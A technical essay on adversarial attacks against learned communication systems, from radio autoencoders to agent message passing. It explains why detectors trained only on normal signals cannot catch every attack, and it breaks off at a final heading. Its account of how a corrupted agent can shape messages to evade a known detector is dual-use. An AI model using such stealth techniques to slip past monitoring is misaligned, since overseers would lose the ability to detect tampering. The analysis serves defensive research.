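# Why adversarial defences at the receiver of learned communication systems are hard to make complete

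## How learned communication systems work and where a receiver's detector sits

In a learned communication system, neural networks, usually trained together, encode messages at the sender and decode them at the receiver. In a conventional radio link, engineers design each stage by hand. One algorithm compresses the data, another adds redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors, and a modulator turns the resulting bits into a waveform. A learned system replaces some or all of these stages with networks that learn their own code. The same idea applies without a radio when robots or software agents learn what to tell one another.

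Small, deliberately chosen changes to its input can make a neural network produce the wrong output, so an attacker who adds the right faint signal to a transmission may cause the receiver to misread it. A common defence is a normal-only detector, which learns only from unattacked signals and flags whatever scores as unusual. But an attacker can also shape the added signal so that the result looks normal, and there is an argument that no detector of this kind can then catch every attack. The strength of that argument depends on the link, the attacker and the detector, so this section describes them first.

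### Three families of learned system

The simplest learned communication systems are radio autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an obstacle in the middle. In *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer* (O'Shea and Hoydis, 2017), the obstacle is a noisy radio channel. In the paper's (7,4) example, the sender sends 4 bits, so there are 16 possible messages. The encoder turns each message into seven real numbers, normalises them to keep the total energy fixed, and the radio transmits them in seven uses of the channel. A noise layer adds a random Gaussian value to each number. The decoder takes the seven noisy numbers and outputs a probability for each of the 16 messages, and the receiver picks the most probable message.

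Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise the probability assigned to the correct message. With only 791 adjustable parameters, the system matched the error rate of an optimally decoded Hamming (7,4) code, a classical code that also carries four bits in seven symbols. It works because the noise layer makes the encoder place its 16 messages far enough apart for the decoder to distinguish them through random noise. Training does not include deliberately chosen noise.

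Deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC) extends the idea from a short list of messages to images and other rich sources. In *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*, Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz (2018) trained one convolutional network to map pixel values directly to radio symbols under a power limit, and another to map the noisy symbols back to pixels, using the picture's average squared error as the loss. The system has no separate compression step or explicit error-correcting code. As the channel gets worse, the DeepJSCC picture degrades gradually, whereas a conventional link works well until channel quality drops below the level the link was designed for and then fails abruptly.

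That gracefulness makes attacks harder to spot, because the decoder produces an image from any set of symbols and so no codeword is invalid. An image is usually said to be "misread" when the error in the output exceeds a stated level. Researchers often call such systems "semantic communication" because training can target the meaning or task instead of exact pixels. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* that these systems can fail at their task while packet delivery and bit error rates, the usual measures of a healthy link, stay within acceptable bounds.

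In the third family, the sender and receiver are cooperating agents. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a training method that connects one agent's output directly to another agent's input, so that corrections for the receiver's mistakes pass back through the channel and adjust the sender too. The agents can send any list of numbers that proves useful. In *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), each agent encodes its local observations, sends the encoding to every neighbour within range, and acts on a combination of what it receives. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), the messages are feature maps, the intermediate activations of a neural network.

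Some language-model agents now communicate by passing each other their key-value cache, the stored intermediate results that a model's attention layers reuse, instead of text. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that when all agents share the same architecture, one agent's cache can be used directly in the next agent's attention layers without further training. These models were never trained together as sender and receiver, but the receiver has the same problem as in other learned communication systems, because it must judge a long list of numbers that no person can read.

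### How close these systems are to use

Most work on learned communication systems is still research. The use closest to deployment is compressing the report that a phone sends to a base station about the state of the radio channel. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile standards, calls the paired neural networks "two-sided AI models". Its *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026), a working document for a February 2026 meeting, describes this use as moving from study to specification. Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* describes an over-the-air test of the same function.

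Learned transmission of data itself has reached the testbed stage. Oh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Foundations of Two-Sided AI Models for 6G*, built a paired encoder and decoder into a working 5G protocol stack that carried live internet traffic. Using a standard model of a rural channel, they measured more than four times the uplink throughput of conventional 5G when the signal was weak. Their learned receiver passes its output to the ordinary 5G error-correcting decoder, so the system is only partly learned, and results on attacks against fully learned links don't automatically apply to it.

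*6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of the end of June 2026, the 6G radio study was due to finish in June 2027, with specification work running from March 2027 to December 2028 and commercial launch around 2030. 3GPP does not plan to standardise the AI models themselves, only supporting functions such as data collection and performance monitoring. The standard will therefore include no reference decoder for attackers to study or defenders to certify.

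### Where an attack enters

For a radio link, a single line describes what reaches the receiver:

y = x + n + d

Here x is the signal, n is noise, and d is the perturbation, a signal that an attacker adds to make the receiver misread the transmission. Without an attack, d is zero. *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019) uses this model and measures the attacker's strength by the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of d divided by the power of x, both measured at the receiver. Engineers quote it in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A PSR of −10 dB means the perturbation has 10% of the signal's power, and −20 dB means 1%. Amplitude scales with the square root of power, so the perturbation's typical amplitude is about 32% of the signal's at −10 dB and 10% at −20 dB.

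An attacker on the channel controls only d. Radio is a broadcast medium, so nobody can stop a nearby transmitter from adding energy to it, but the attacker faces several handicaps. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, stress that the perturbation travels through its own channel, which weakens it and rotates its phase before it arrives. The d that reaches the receiver can therefore differ from the one the attacker chose, and it may also be mistimed. The attacker usually doesn't know which message is being sent either, so much of the radio literature concerns universal perturbations, which work on many different transmissions.

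A corrupted sender has none of these problems. It is a legitimate member of the system that a fault or an attacker has taken over, and it transmits another signal, x′, in place of x. We can still write the change as a perturbation, d = x′ − x, but the corrupted sender has the exact x and transmits with perfect timing. The sensible limit on the attack is now the number of senders the attacker controls, and perhaps the range of values a message may take, rather than received power. Message authentication proves who sent a message, so it does not help against a corrupted sender.

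### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a chosen direction, so that a network gives the wrong output. A linear decoder shows why the direction matters. Suppose a receiver takes 100 numbers, each of typical size 1, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, and adds up the products. It reads message A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. One transmission of A gives a total of +8. Random interference of size 0.1 on each number mostly cancels out in the sum and shifts the total by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can instead give each change of 0.1 the sign opposite to its weight. Each change then lowers the total by 0.1, so the total falls by 10, to −2, and the receiver reads B. Both kinds of interference have the same power, a PSR of −20 dB.

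The attack worked because the weights fitted the signal badly. If every weight had had the same sign as the number it multiplied, the total would have been about 100, and the attacker would have needed interference as strong as the signal itself. Deep networks are nonlinear, but they behave roughly linearly near any particular input. Sadeghi and Larsson start by approximating the decoder's loss at y + d as L(y) + d·∇L(y), where the gradient ∇L takes the place of the weights. Measurements are needed to tell whether a given decoder is more like the badly fitted receiver or the well fitted one.

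### Building a normal-only detector

The recipe is much the same for all three families.

1. Collect clean examples. These can be raw received signals, the decoder's outputs or internal activations, or messages from agents known to be sound. They should cover the noise levels and channel conditions that the system will meet in use.
2. Learn a score s that is low for normal inputs and high for odd ones. One option is reconstruction error: train a separate autoencoder on clean signals and measure how badly it reproduces a new one. Another is likelihood: fit a probability model to clean signals and use the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns. A third is distance from the nearest typical example.
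3. Decide what false-alarm rate is tolerable, the false-alarm rate being the share of unattacked signals that the detector flags. Then compute the score on clean signals held back from training and place the threshold so that only this share exceeds it. With 10,000 held-back signals and a rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th-highest score.
4. In use, flag any input that scores above the threshold. The receiver can discard it, ask for a repeat or give it less weight.

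At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector on a link carrying 1,000 blocks a second raises ten false alarms every second. Operators therefore have good reason to want a lower rate, but that requires a higher detection threshold, which makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

The detector's position also determines what evidence it can use. In front of the decoder, it works on the raw signal, which contains all of the attacker's changes but also noise that obscures them. A detector placed behind the decoder receives only the decoder's output. In the (7,4) system, that output is 16 probabilities, and if an attack produces a confident wrong answer, they look just like the probabilities for a confident right answer. Communication among agents can provide further evidence, since several senders may describe the same scene. Mitchell and colleagues' filter uses a learned probability model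 of how nearby agents' messages should agree, given their positions. It estimates how likely each neighbour is to be truthful and reduces the influence of doubtful ones, without having trained on an attacker's behaviour.

The Hamming code that O'Shea and Hoydis used as a baseline is simple enough that a detector for it can be worked out by hand. Its 16 codewords are lists of seven values, each +1 or −1, and the closest pairs differ in three places, so they are 3.46 apart. At the noise level used to train the autoencoder, noise power is about 17% of signal power. Suppose the detector scores each received signal by its squared distance to the nearest codeword, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The threshold is then about 3.2, so the detector accepts any signal within about 1.8 of a codeword. The midpoint between two of the closest codewords is 1.73 from each, so the detector accepts signals just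 past the midpoint, which decode to the wrong message.

An attacker who knows which codeword is being sent can push it straight towards one neighbour. At a PSR of −10 dB, the push covers 0.84 of the 1.73 needed to cross the boundary between them, and noise has to supply the rest. Noise carries the signal over that boundary about 2 times in 100,000 without the attack and about 1.6 times in 100 with it. The detector flags roughly two-thirds of these misread signals, because noise has also pushed them sideways, away from both codewords. The remaining third, about one transmission in 200, passes as normal and is decoded wrongly. The calculation favours the attacker in one respect, since it assumes the attacker knows the message being sent.

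### What counts as a complete defence

A defence is complete if it either reads correctly or flags every input within a stated attack budget, at a stated false-alarm rate. The attack budget is the assumed limit on the attacker, such as maximum power or number of corrupted senders. No defence would be complete without this limit, because an attacker with enough power can drown out the real signal and transmit a valid signal of another kind. The false-alarm rate is needed because a detector that flags everything would otherwise count as complete. Noise alone causes occasional unflagged errors on any real link, so the practical test is whether an attacker within the budget can raise the rate of unflagged errors above the rate caused by noise.

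*Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) describes two goals for attackers on agent messages, affecting the target and avoiding detection. Stealth is how hard an attacked signal is to tell from a normal one, and it can only be judged against a specific test. A perturbation that doesn't change the distance score above might be obvious on a spectrum analyser, so a claim that an attack is "undetectable" applies only to the detectors that were tried.

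In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target network's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not, and often develops the attack on a substitute network they built, hoping it will also work on the target. An attacker without the parameters can sometimes still learn most of what a white-box attacker would want to know. Oh and colleagues found in simulation that when two vendors tune their halves of a paired system by exchanging gradients, the vendor on the sending side can reconstruct how the other vendor's decoder responds to small changes in its input, with an error power of about 1.5 parts in a million.

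An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, including its detector. An attacker can know every parameter of the decoder without knowing that a detector exists, so white-box access does not by itself make an attack adaptive. Mitchell and colleagues grade corrupted agents by how much they know about the defence. A "faulty" agent has no aim, and a "naive" agent manipulates messages without suspecting that a detector exists. A "cautious" agent suspects one and keeps its messages within the normal range, while an "omniscient" agent knows the detector and optimises directly against it. Only the omniscient agent's attack is fully adaptive, and a complete defence has to withstand it.

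### The argument and its premises

With those terms fixed, the case against completeness is short.

1. The detector accepts a region of signals. Noise scatters clean signals, so a detector with a tolerable false-alarm rate has to accept a spread of them.
2. The receiver misreads some of the signals in that region.
3. An attacker can find such signals and transmit them within the attack budget.

If all three hold, some attack gets through unflagged and the defence is not complete. Each of them can fail, though.

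Premise 1 is almost certainly true for a noisy analogue link, but the size and shape of the region are open questions. A better score can shrink the region, within the limits that apply to any statistical test. For digital messages, authentication can almost eliminate the region for outsiders.

Whether a signal is misread depends on what the sender transmitted as well as on what arrived. Even an ordinary codeword is misread if the sender meant a different one. Premise 2 therefore fails when every accepted signal that the attacker can reach from the true one still decodes correctly. In the Hamming example, this would happen if the codewords were much further apart or the attacker's budget were much smaller.

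A smooth decoder also makes a system harder to attack. In *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) derived a lower bound on the power an attacker needs to raise a DeepJSCC system's distortion from its unattacked level D₀ to a target D*. The bound is (√D* − √D₀)²/G², where G is the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a change in its input, and the derivation treats the decoder as locally linear. They argue that training with noise keeps G small, and in their experiments DeepJSCC took up to 14 to 16 times as much attack power as a classical system to reach the same distortion. Sadeghi and Larsson found the opposite for a small radio autoencoder, which did worse under attack than the classical Hamming code, so whether a learned system is more robust than a classical one probably depends on the system.

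Premise 3 matters most in practice. Even if a harmful, normal-looking signal exists, an attacker may not be able to compute it, and a computed signal may not work after it passes through an unknown channel, arrives at the wrong moment and combines with an unknown message. A corrupted sender avoids nearly all of these obstacles, so premise 3 is much more likely to hold for agent messages than for radio.

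## What any statistical test can detect when the attacker imitates normal signals

A better score can shrink the set of signals that a detector accepts, but how much the attacked signals differ statistically from clean ones limits this improvement. More training data and larger networks can bring a detector closer to that limit but not past it.

### The limit on every test

Call the probability distribution of clean received signals P and that of attacked ones Q. However complicated a detector is, in the end it divides all possible signals into those it flags and those it accepts. Let R be the flagged set. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a clean signal falls in R, or P(R). The miss rate, the share of attacked signals that the detector accepts, is 1 − Q(R). Adding the two gives

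false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [Q(R) − P(R)]

The best choice of R makes Q(R) − P(R) as large as possible. Statisticians call that largest value the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For any detector, then,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

A detector that flags 1% of signals at random has false-alarm and miss rates that sum to 1, and no test can lower that sum by more than the total variation. If the total variation is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 11% of attacks. Passing the signal through another network first doesn't raise this limit, because it only changes R, the set of signals the detector flags.

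The best possible test flags every signal that is more probable under Q, the distribution of the attacker's signals, than under P, the distribution of normal signals. A designer would need to know both distributions to build it. A detector trained only on normal signals learns only P, so it usually performs worse than the best possible test.

Total variation is hard to compute for long signals. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(q/p) over attacked signals, is easier, because n independent samples have n times the divergence of one. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

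TV ≤ √(D/2)

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) used this reasoning in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* to calculate how faint a radio transmission must be to escape notice, and the calculation carries over to attacks. Control engineers use the same divergence to define stealth against the best possible test. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017), an attack is "strictly stealthy" if the divergence is zero and "ε-stealthy" if the long-run divergence per observation is at most ε.

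### Interference under a known noise level

Suppose the receiver already knows what the sender transmitted and exactly how strong the noise is. This is an easy case for the defender, because the receiver can subtract the signal and examine what remains. The noise is Gaussian, and an attacker adds fresh random Gaussian interference with one tenth of its power. Each sample still follows a bell curve centred on zero, but the variance rises from 1 to 1.1 in units of the noise power. The divergence per real-valued sample is

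D = (0.1 − ln 1.1)/2 ≈ 0.0023

Fourteen samples, or two blocks of O'Shea and Hoydis's (7,4) system, have a total divergence of 0.033. By Pinsker's inequality the total variation is then at most 0.13, so any test's two error rates add up to at least 0.87. For 256 samples the sum is at least 0.45. Beyond about 850 samples the inequality is no longer useful, but in this example we can calculate the smallest possible sum exactly, because the best test adds up the squares of the samples and flags large totals.

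| Samples | Minimum sum of error rates (Pinsker) | Actual sum for the best test | Attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2% |
| 256 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 12% |
| 10,000 | no useful bound | below 0.001 | over 99.99% |

Interference this weak does little damage by itself, since it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by only 0.4 dB. The example illustrates how much energy an attacker can hide.

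The interference also has to be unpredictable to escape detection. If the attacker repeats one fixed waveform of the same power and the defender knows its shape, the receiver can correlate its samples against that shape. With 256 samples, the error rates of this test add up to about 0.01 instead of 0.59. A universal perturbation can be a fixed waveform, so reusing it risks detection. However, a normal-only detector has no copy of the waveform to compare against. Some simulated attacks on learned radio links also train the perturbation to resemble channel noise.

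### When the noise level is uncertain

Real noise power drifts with temperature and nearby transmissions. If the designers know it only to within 0.5 dB, the true level may be up to 12% above the nominal value or 11% below it. A detector that measures total power then needs a threshold of at least 1.12 times the nominal value, or it will raise false alarms when the noise is naturally high. When the noise is at its nominal level, the attack in the example brings the total to 1.10, which is below the threshold, so the detector accepts it. Collecting more samples makes detection less likely, because the measured power gets closer to 1.10.

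Tandra and Sahai named this effect in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (2008). Below a certain signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), called the "SNR wall", a detector can't be reliable across the whole range of possible noise levels, however long it observes the channel. In the 0.5 dB case, the noise power lies between 0.89 and 1.12 times its nominal value. An energy test has to distinguish the quietest noise plus interference from the loudest clean noise, so the wall is at the difference between them, 23% of the nominal noise power. An attack at 10% is well below that. The attacker still risks detection, because if the noise happens to be more than 2% above nominal, the interference pushes the total past 1.12 and a long measurement exposes it.

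Designers can lower the wall by having the receiver switch its input from the antenna to a matched load, a resistor that lets it measure its own amplifier's noise with no outside signal present. They can also choose a score that does not depend on the noise power, such as one that compares the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix to show whether some directions carry more power than others. But Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016), in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, proved that this score also has a wall when the amount of correlation between noise samples, called noise colouring, is uncertain.

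In general, how well a detector can spot an attack depends on the distance from the attacked distribution to the nearest clean distribution that the detector has to tolerate. A detector that must work across many channels and noise levels has to tolerate many clean distributions.

### The square-root law

When the noise level is known, a longer observation helps the defender. For weak interference, the divergence per sample is about r²/4, where r is the interference power divided by the noise power. An attacker can keep the total variation over n samples below ε if r stays below about 2√2·ε/√n. With ε = 0.1, that allows interference of 1.8% of the noise power over 256 samples, 0.28% over 10,000 and 0.028% over a million.

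This calculation is the core of the square-root law of covert communication. Bash and colleagues consider a sender, Alice, who wants to send Bob a message without a warden, Willie, noticing. She can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel. If she tries to send more as n grows, either Willie detects her with near certainty, with only a power meter, or Bob can't decode the message reliably. The law assumes Gaussian noise, a secret that Alice and Bob share in advance, and a known minimum level for Willie's noise. Without the secret, Willie could find Alice's signal by decoding it as Bob does.

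The attacker takes Alice's place and the receiver takes Willie's. The attacker has no Bob to send bits to, so the limit on bits does not apply, but the limit on energy does. The total energy an attacker can hide grows only as √n, so it rises tenfold when the attack lasts a hundred times as long. An attacker who interferes constantly must therefore make the interference fainter over time, and may do better to attack only rarely. Bash and colleagues compare their law with one from steganography, hiding messages in innocent-looking files, where only about √n of n symbols can safely change. If the same scaling holds for attacks on whole blocks, an attacker could spoil something like 100 blocks in 10,000 but only 1,000 in a million. A receiver that pools evidence over a long period might then limit the share of misread blocks without being able to identify them, which is useful but not a complete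 defence.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, proved the same scaling for discrete channels, provided that the distribution the warden receives during silence is not a mixture of the distributions that other symbols produce. If it is such a mixture, a sender can reproduce the silence distribution exactly by choosing those symbols at random in the right proportions. An attacker on a busy communication link may be in a similar position, since ordinary messages offer many normal patterns to imitate.

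### Why a perfectly hidden attack can still do harm

An attack can do harm even when attacked signals have exactly the same distribution as clean ones, because harm depends on the joint distribution of the sent message m and the received signal y. The receiver has only y. The decoder's outputs also keep the same distribution under such an attack, so nothing about the receiver's behaviour changes on average.

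An attacker can flip every bit on a link that carries one bit per transmission, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Every received bit is then wrong, but the sequence is still half zeros and half ones in random order. The total variation distance between clean and attacked y is therefore zero, so no test on y can do better than guessing whether an attack took place.

A swap like this leaves the distribution of messages unchanged only if the messages are equally common. Suppose a sensor reports "fire" 1% of the time and "no fire" otherwise, and the attacker changes every "fire" to "no fire". The total variation distance between the normal and attacked distributions of a single report is only 0.01, even though the receiver loses every fire report. The attack becomes easier to detect over many reports, because without an attack, 460 independent reports in a row would contain no "fire" less than 1%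 of the time.

A weaker version of the objection is correct. A misread is an event in the joint distribution of the message m and the received signal y, so an attack that raises the misread rate by 10 percentage points must change that distribution by at least 0.1 in total variation. If the receiver could test m and y together, it could detect a very harmful attack.

The same gap appears in control systems. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) studies machines that steer by camera, such as a car that keeps to its lane. The attacker replaces the camera images and other sensor readings with plausible ones that convey a false position. The paper requires the attack to stay hidden from every possible detector, and proves conditions under which it can still force the system into an unsafe state. If the attacker can estimate the true state accurately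 enough, they can make the probability of staying hidden as close to 1 as they like. The most vulnerable systems are those that drift away quickly without control but that the controller normally brings back quickly, so good control in ordinary operation can help an attack hide. This attacker can replace entire readings with no limit on their size, so the result is more relevant to a corrupted sender than to someone adding weak interference to a radio signal.

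### What imitation costs the attacker

*Keyless Authentication for AWGN Channels* (Graves, Beemer and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest way to turn one valid codeword into another. The sender transmits x(M), the codeword for message M, and the attacker adds x(a) − x(M), where a is a different message. The two copies of x(M) cancel, so the receiver gets x(a), just as if the sender had chosen a.

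To do this over the air, the attacker must know the codebook, the message, and the channel well enough to cancel the original signal at the receiver. A phase error of 10 degrees leaves 3% of the original signal's power, and an error of 60 degrees leaves as much power as the original signal had.

Turning one codeword into another also takes a lot of power. In the Hamming code, the closest codewords differ in three of their seven values. Changing +1 to −1 takes a step of 2, which has an energy of 4, so three changes need an energy of 12, while the whole signal has an energy of 7. That is a PSR of +2.3 dB. For two unrelated codewords of equal power, it is about +3 dB, or twice the power of the signal. The −10 dB attack on the Hamming code needed much less power because it relied on noise to help cause the misreads, which also made most of them detectable.

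An attacker may need less power to imitate normal signals in a DeepJSCC system. The encoder is a continuous function, so slightly different pictures have slightly different codewords, and a weaker attacker can move the signal to the codeword of a slightly wrong picture. A corrupted sender needs no extra power.

The attacker only has to reproduce the distribution of normal signals, not any particular codeword. Finding the least distortion needed to turn one distribution into another is an optimal transport problem. *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) uses optimal transport to define a "security margin", the largest average distortion per sample that an attacker can introduce while a test with enough data can still reliably distinguish the two sources. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) extends the analysis to attackers who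 can also distort the normal signals. If the distortion measure is a true distance, only the sum of the two distortions matters, so distorting normal signals helps the attacker as much as distorting the attack signals by the same amount.

### How randomness, pilots and second sensors narrow the gap

Exact imitation becomes much harder if the sender adds something that the attacker can't predict. In an example from Graves and colleagues, the sender transmits 0s and 1s, the attacker can add −1, 0 or 1 to each, and the receiver gets the sum. The sender also flips each symbol at random with a small probability p. If the attacker adds 1 to what should be a 0, the sender may, with probability p, have transmitted a 1 instead. The receiver then gets a 2, which never occurs without an attack. If the attacker alters k symbols, the attack goes undetected with a probability of at most (1 − p)^k, which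 is about 0.6% for p = 5% and k = 100.

For Gaussian channels, their sender adds faint noise whose strength varies from symbol to symbol in a pattern that depends on the message. To forge another message, the attacker has to remove some of this noise, but it can't remove it fully using a noisy copy of the transmission, and the receiver detects the excess. The attacker in this model has unlimited power, knows the message and observes the whole transmission before acting. Even so, the chance of a successful forgery falls towards zero as the blocks get longer, and the loss in data rate becomes negligible. The defence fails only if the attacker's copy is noiseless. However, it relies on the receiver knowing its own noise power, so the 0.5 dB uncertainty from the earlier example would probably weaken it unless the sender added considerably more noise.

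*Authentication Against a Myopic Adversary* (Bakshi, Beemer and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who knows the encoding procedure and sees a noisy version of the transmission, but doesn't know the message in advance. It proves that with a randomised encoder and no shared key, a channel allows authenticated communication either at its full normal rate or not at all. On a simple binary channel where the attacker's view is noisy but clearer than the receiver's, a deterministic encoder achieves an authenticated rate of zero, while a randomised one achieves the full rate. The radio autoencoder and DeepJSCC encoders described earlier are deterministic, so they lack this protection.

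A secret key gives a more familiar kind of protection against outsiders. In *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008), an attacker succeeds with probability 2^−H(K), where H(K) is the key's randomness in bits, if the attacker's channel is not less noisy than the receiver's. With 20 bits of randomness, this probability is about one in a million.

Pilots are symbols that the receiver knows in advance, so it can use them to test m and y together. An attacker who knows where the pilots are can avoid corrupting them, so they work best if their positions are secret and they look like ordinary data. If 5% of blocks are hidden pilots and the attacker corrupts 60 blocks, the chance of missing every pilot is just under 5%.

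A second sensor allows a weaker version of the same test, because its reading is related to the message and the receiver can check whether the two agree. The attacker then has to preserve that relationship or corrupt the second sensor too. Khazraei and colleagues note that a stealthy attacker may need to compromise more than the camera. Mitchell and colleagues' filter for agent messages uses neighbouring agents as the additional sensors. The benefit depends on how closely the readings normally agree and how many of them the attacker controls.

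### What a detector can learn from normal signals alone

Most of these limits describe the best test for a known attack distribution, but a normal-only detector is built without that information. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that every such detector cannot distinguish some other distribution from clean data. The proof assumes that the detector judges one input at a time by reducing it to a score, and that different inputs can share a score. Another distribution can then use only some of the inputs that share a score and still produce every score as often as clean data does. The detector flags this distribution exactly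 as often as it flags clean data, which is no better than guessing. This holds even if the score is computed from the exact distribution of clean data.

For example, a power meter can't distinguish attacked noise from clean noise if both have the same distribution of energies, even if the attacked noise always points in one direction. A test that measures direction would detect the attack. So the theorem shows that every detector has a blind spot, but the blind spot can differ between detectors. The theorem also doesn't establish that signals in the blind spot make the decoder fail or that an attacker can produce them.

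Zhang and colleagues also show that no test is perfect when normal and abnormal inputs overlap. They doubt that this explains the well-known failures on images. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, often assign higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to their own training pictures. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, so Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the learned models. On a noisy radio link, by contrast, some overlap always exists because Gaussian noise can produce any signal, however rarely. The total variation determines how much that overlap limits a test.

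*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that even a perfect model of normal data would not solve the problem. Many detectors flag inputs with a low probability density, but density depends on the choice of coordinates. An engineer can record a radio sample as two voltages or as an amplitude and a phase. For Gaussian noise, the same sample near zero has the highest density in the first system and almost the lowest in the second.

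Le Lan and Dinh show that, for continuous data with positive density on a convex region, some reversible change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so that no input has a lower density than any other. They conclude that density scores depend on hidden assumptions about what counts as an anomaly. The total variation limit does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing them alters both densities by the same factor and leaves the ratio q/p unchanged. However, the designer has to specify what attacks look like to use that ratio.

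A broader theoretical question is whether a detector could learn to recognise abnormal inputs if it had enough normal examples. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a question in PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, which studies when a learner can get close to the lowest possible error with high probability. The later journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), gives a necessary condition for learnability and several impossibility theorems, but notes that some of the conditions behind those theorems may not hold in practice.

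In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that normal examples are not always enough to learn to detect abnormal ones, even if the two never overlap, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many boundaries. They also showed that the task becomes learnable if there is a known gap between normal and abnormal inputs. A detector can then accept anything closer to a training example than the width of the gap and flag everything else. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, it is possible to say in advance how many examples are enough. Sufficiently smooth densities help in a similar way.

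A gap is a reasonable assumption for telling cats from aeroplanes. An attacker deliberately violates that assumption by placing signals as close to normal ones as the attack requires. On a radio link, Gaussian noise removes the gap anyway. The learning results also concern average error on a fixed abnormal distribution, but an adaptive attacker chooses the distribution after studying the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed partly because they face "average-case" samples.

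Using the decoder's confidence as the score does not avoid these problems. *Position: supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection* argues that a classifier trained only on normal classes can't be expected to identify outliers, since one trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane. A radio autoencoder's decoder is this kind of classifier, and its classes are 16 messages.

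The impossibility results apply to detectors that must handle every possible abnormal distribution. A complete defence only has to handle harmful signals within the attack budget, although detecting every small harmful perturbation is about as hard as correcting it.

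## Why detecting an attack is about as hard as correcting it

Detecting tampering is about as hard for a receiver as reading the message correctly in spite of it. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that withstands every attack up to a distance e can turn it into a classifier that withstands every attack up to e/2. A classifier here means any decoder that picks one answer from a fixed list, such as the radio autoencoder's.

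The new classifier is far too slow to use, but building it takes no extra training data. Researchers have tried for a decade to build robust classifiers, with limited success, so they have a fair idea of which claims about them are believable. The theorem lets researchers judge claims about detectors in the same way.

### The theorem and its proof

Let x be a clean input, y its correct label, and d a measure of distance between inputs. The detector f gives each input either a label or an alarm. Tramèr defines its robust risk with detection at distance e as the share of clean inputs for which at least one of these holds:

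- f raises an alarm on x itself or gives it the wrong label.
- For some x̂ within distance e of x, f gives a wrong label and raises no alarm.

The first condition rules out a detector that flags everything. A classifier never flags an input, so its robust risk at distance e is the share of clean inputs that it already mislabels or that an attacker can push to a wrong label by moving them at most e.

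The new classifier, g, handles a received input x̂ as follows.

1. Run f on x̂. If f gives a label, output it.
2. If f raises an alarm, search the points within e/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and output that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

To see why g works, take any clean x on which f is robust at distance e, and let the attacker move it to some x̂ no more than e/2 away. If f accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is well within e of x. If f raises an alarm, the search is bound to find something, since x itself is within e/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find a different point x′ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that point can be:

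d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

So x′ is also within e of x, and since f accepts it, its label must be correct. Wherever f is robust at e, g is robust at e/2, so g's robust risk is no higher than f's robust risk with detection.

The search in step 2 makes g slow. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255. If each value can change by up to 4 in either direction, the search has 9^3072 candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

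On a radio link, the distance between signals corresponds to amplitude, so halving it divides the perturbation's power by four, a drop of 6 dB. A detector that withstood every perturbation up to a PSR of −10 dB would therefore yield a decoder that withstood every perturbation up to about −16 dB.

### The same trade-off in error-correcting codes

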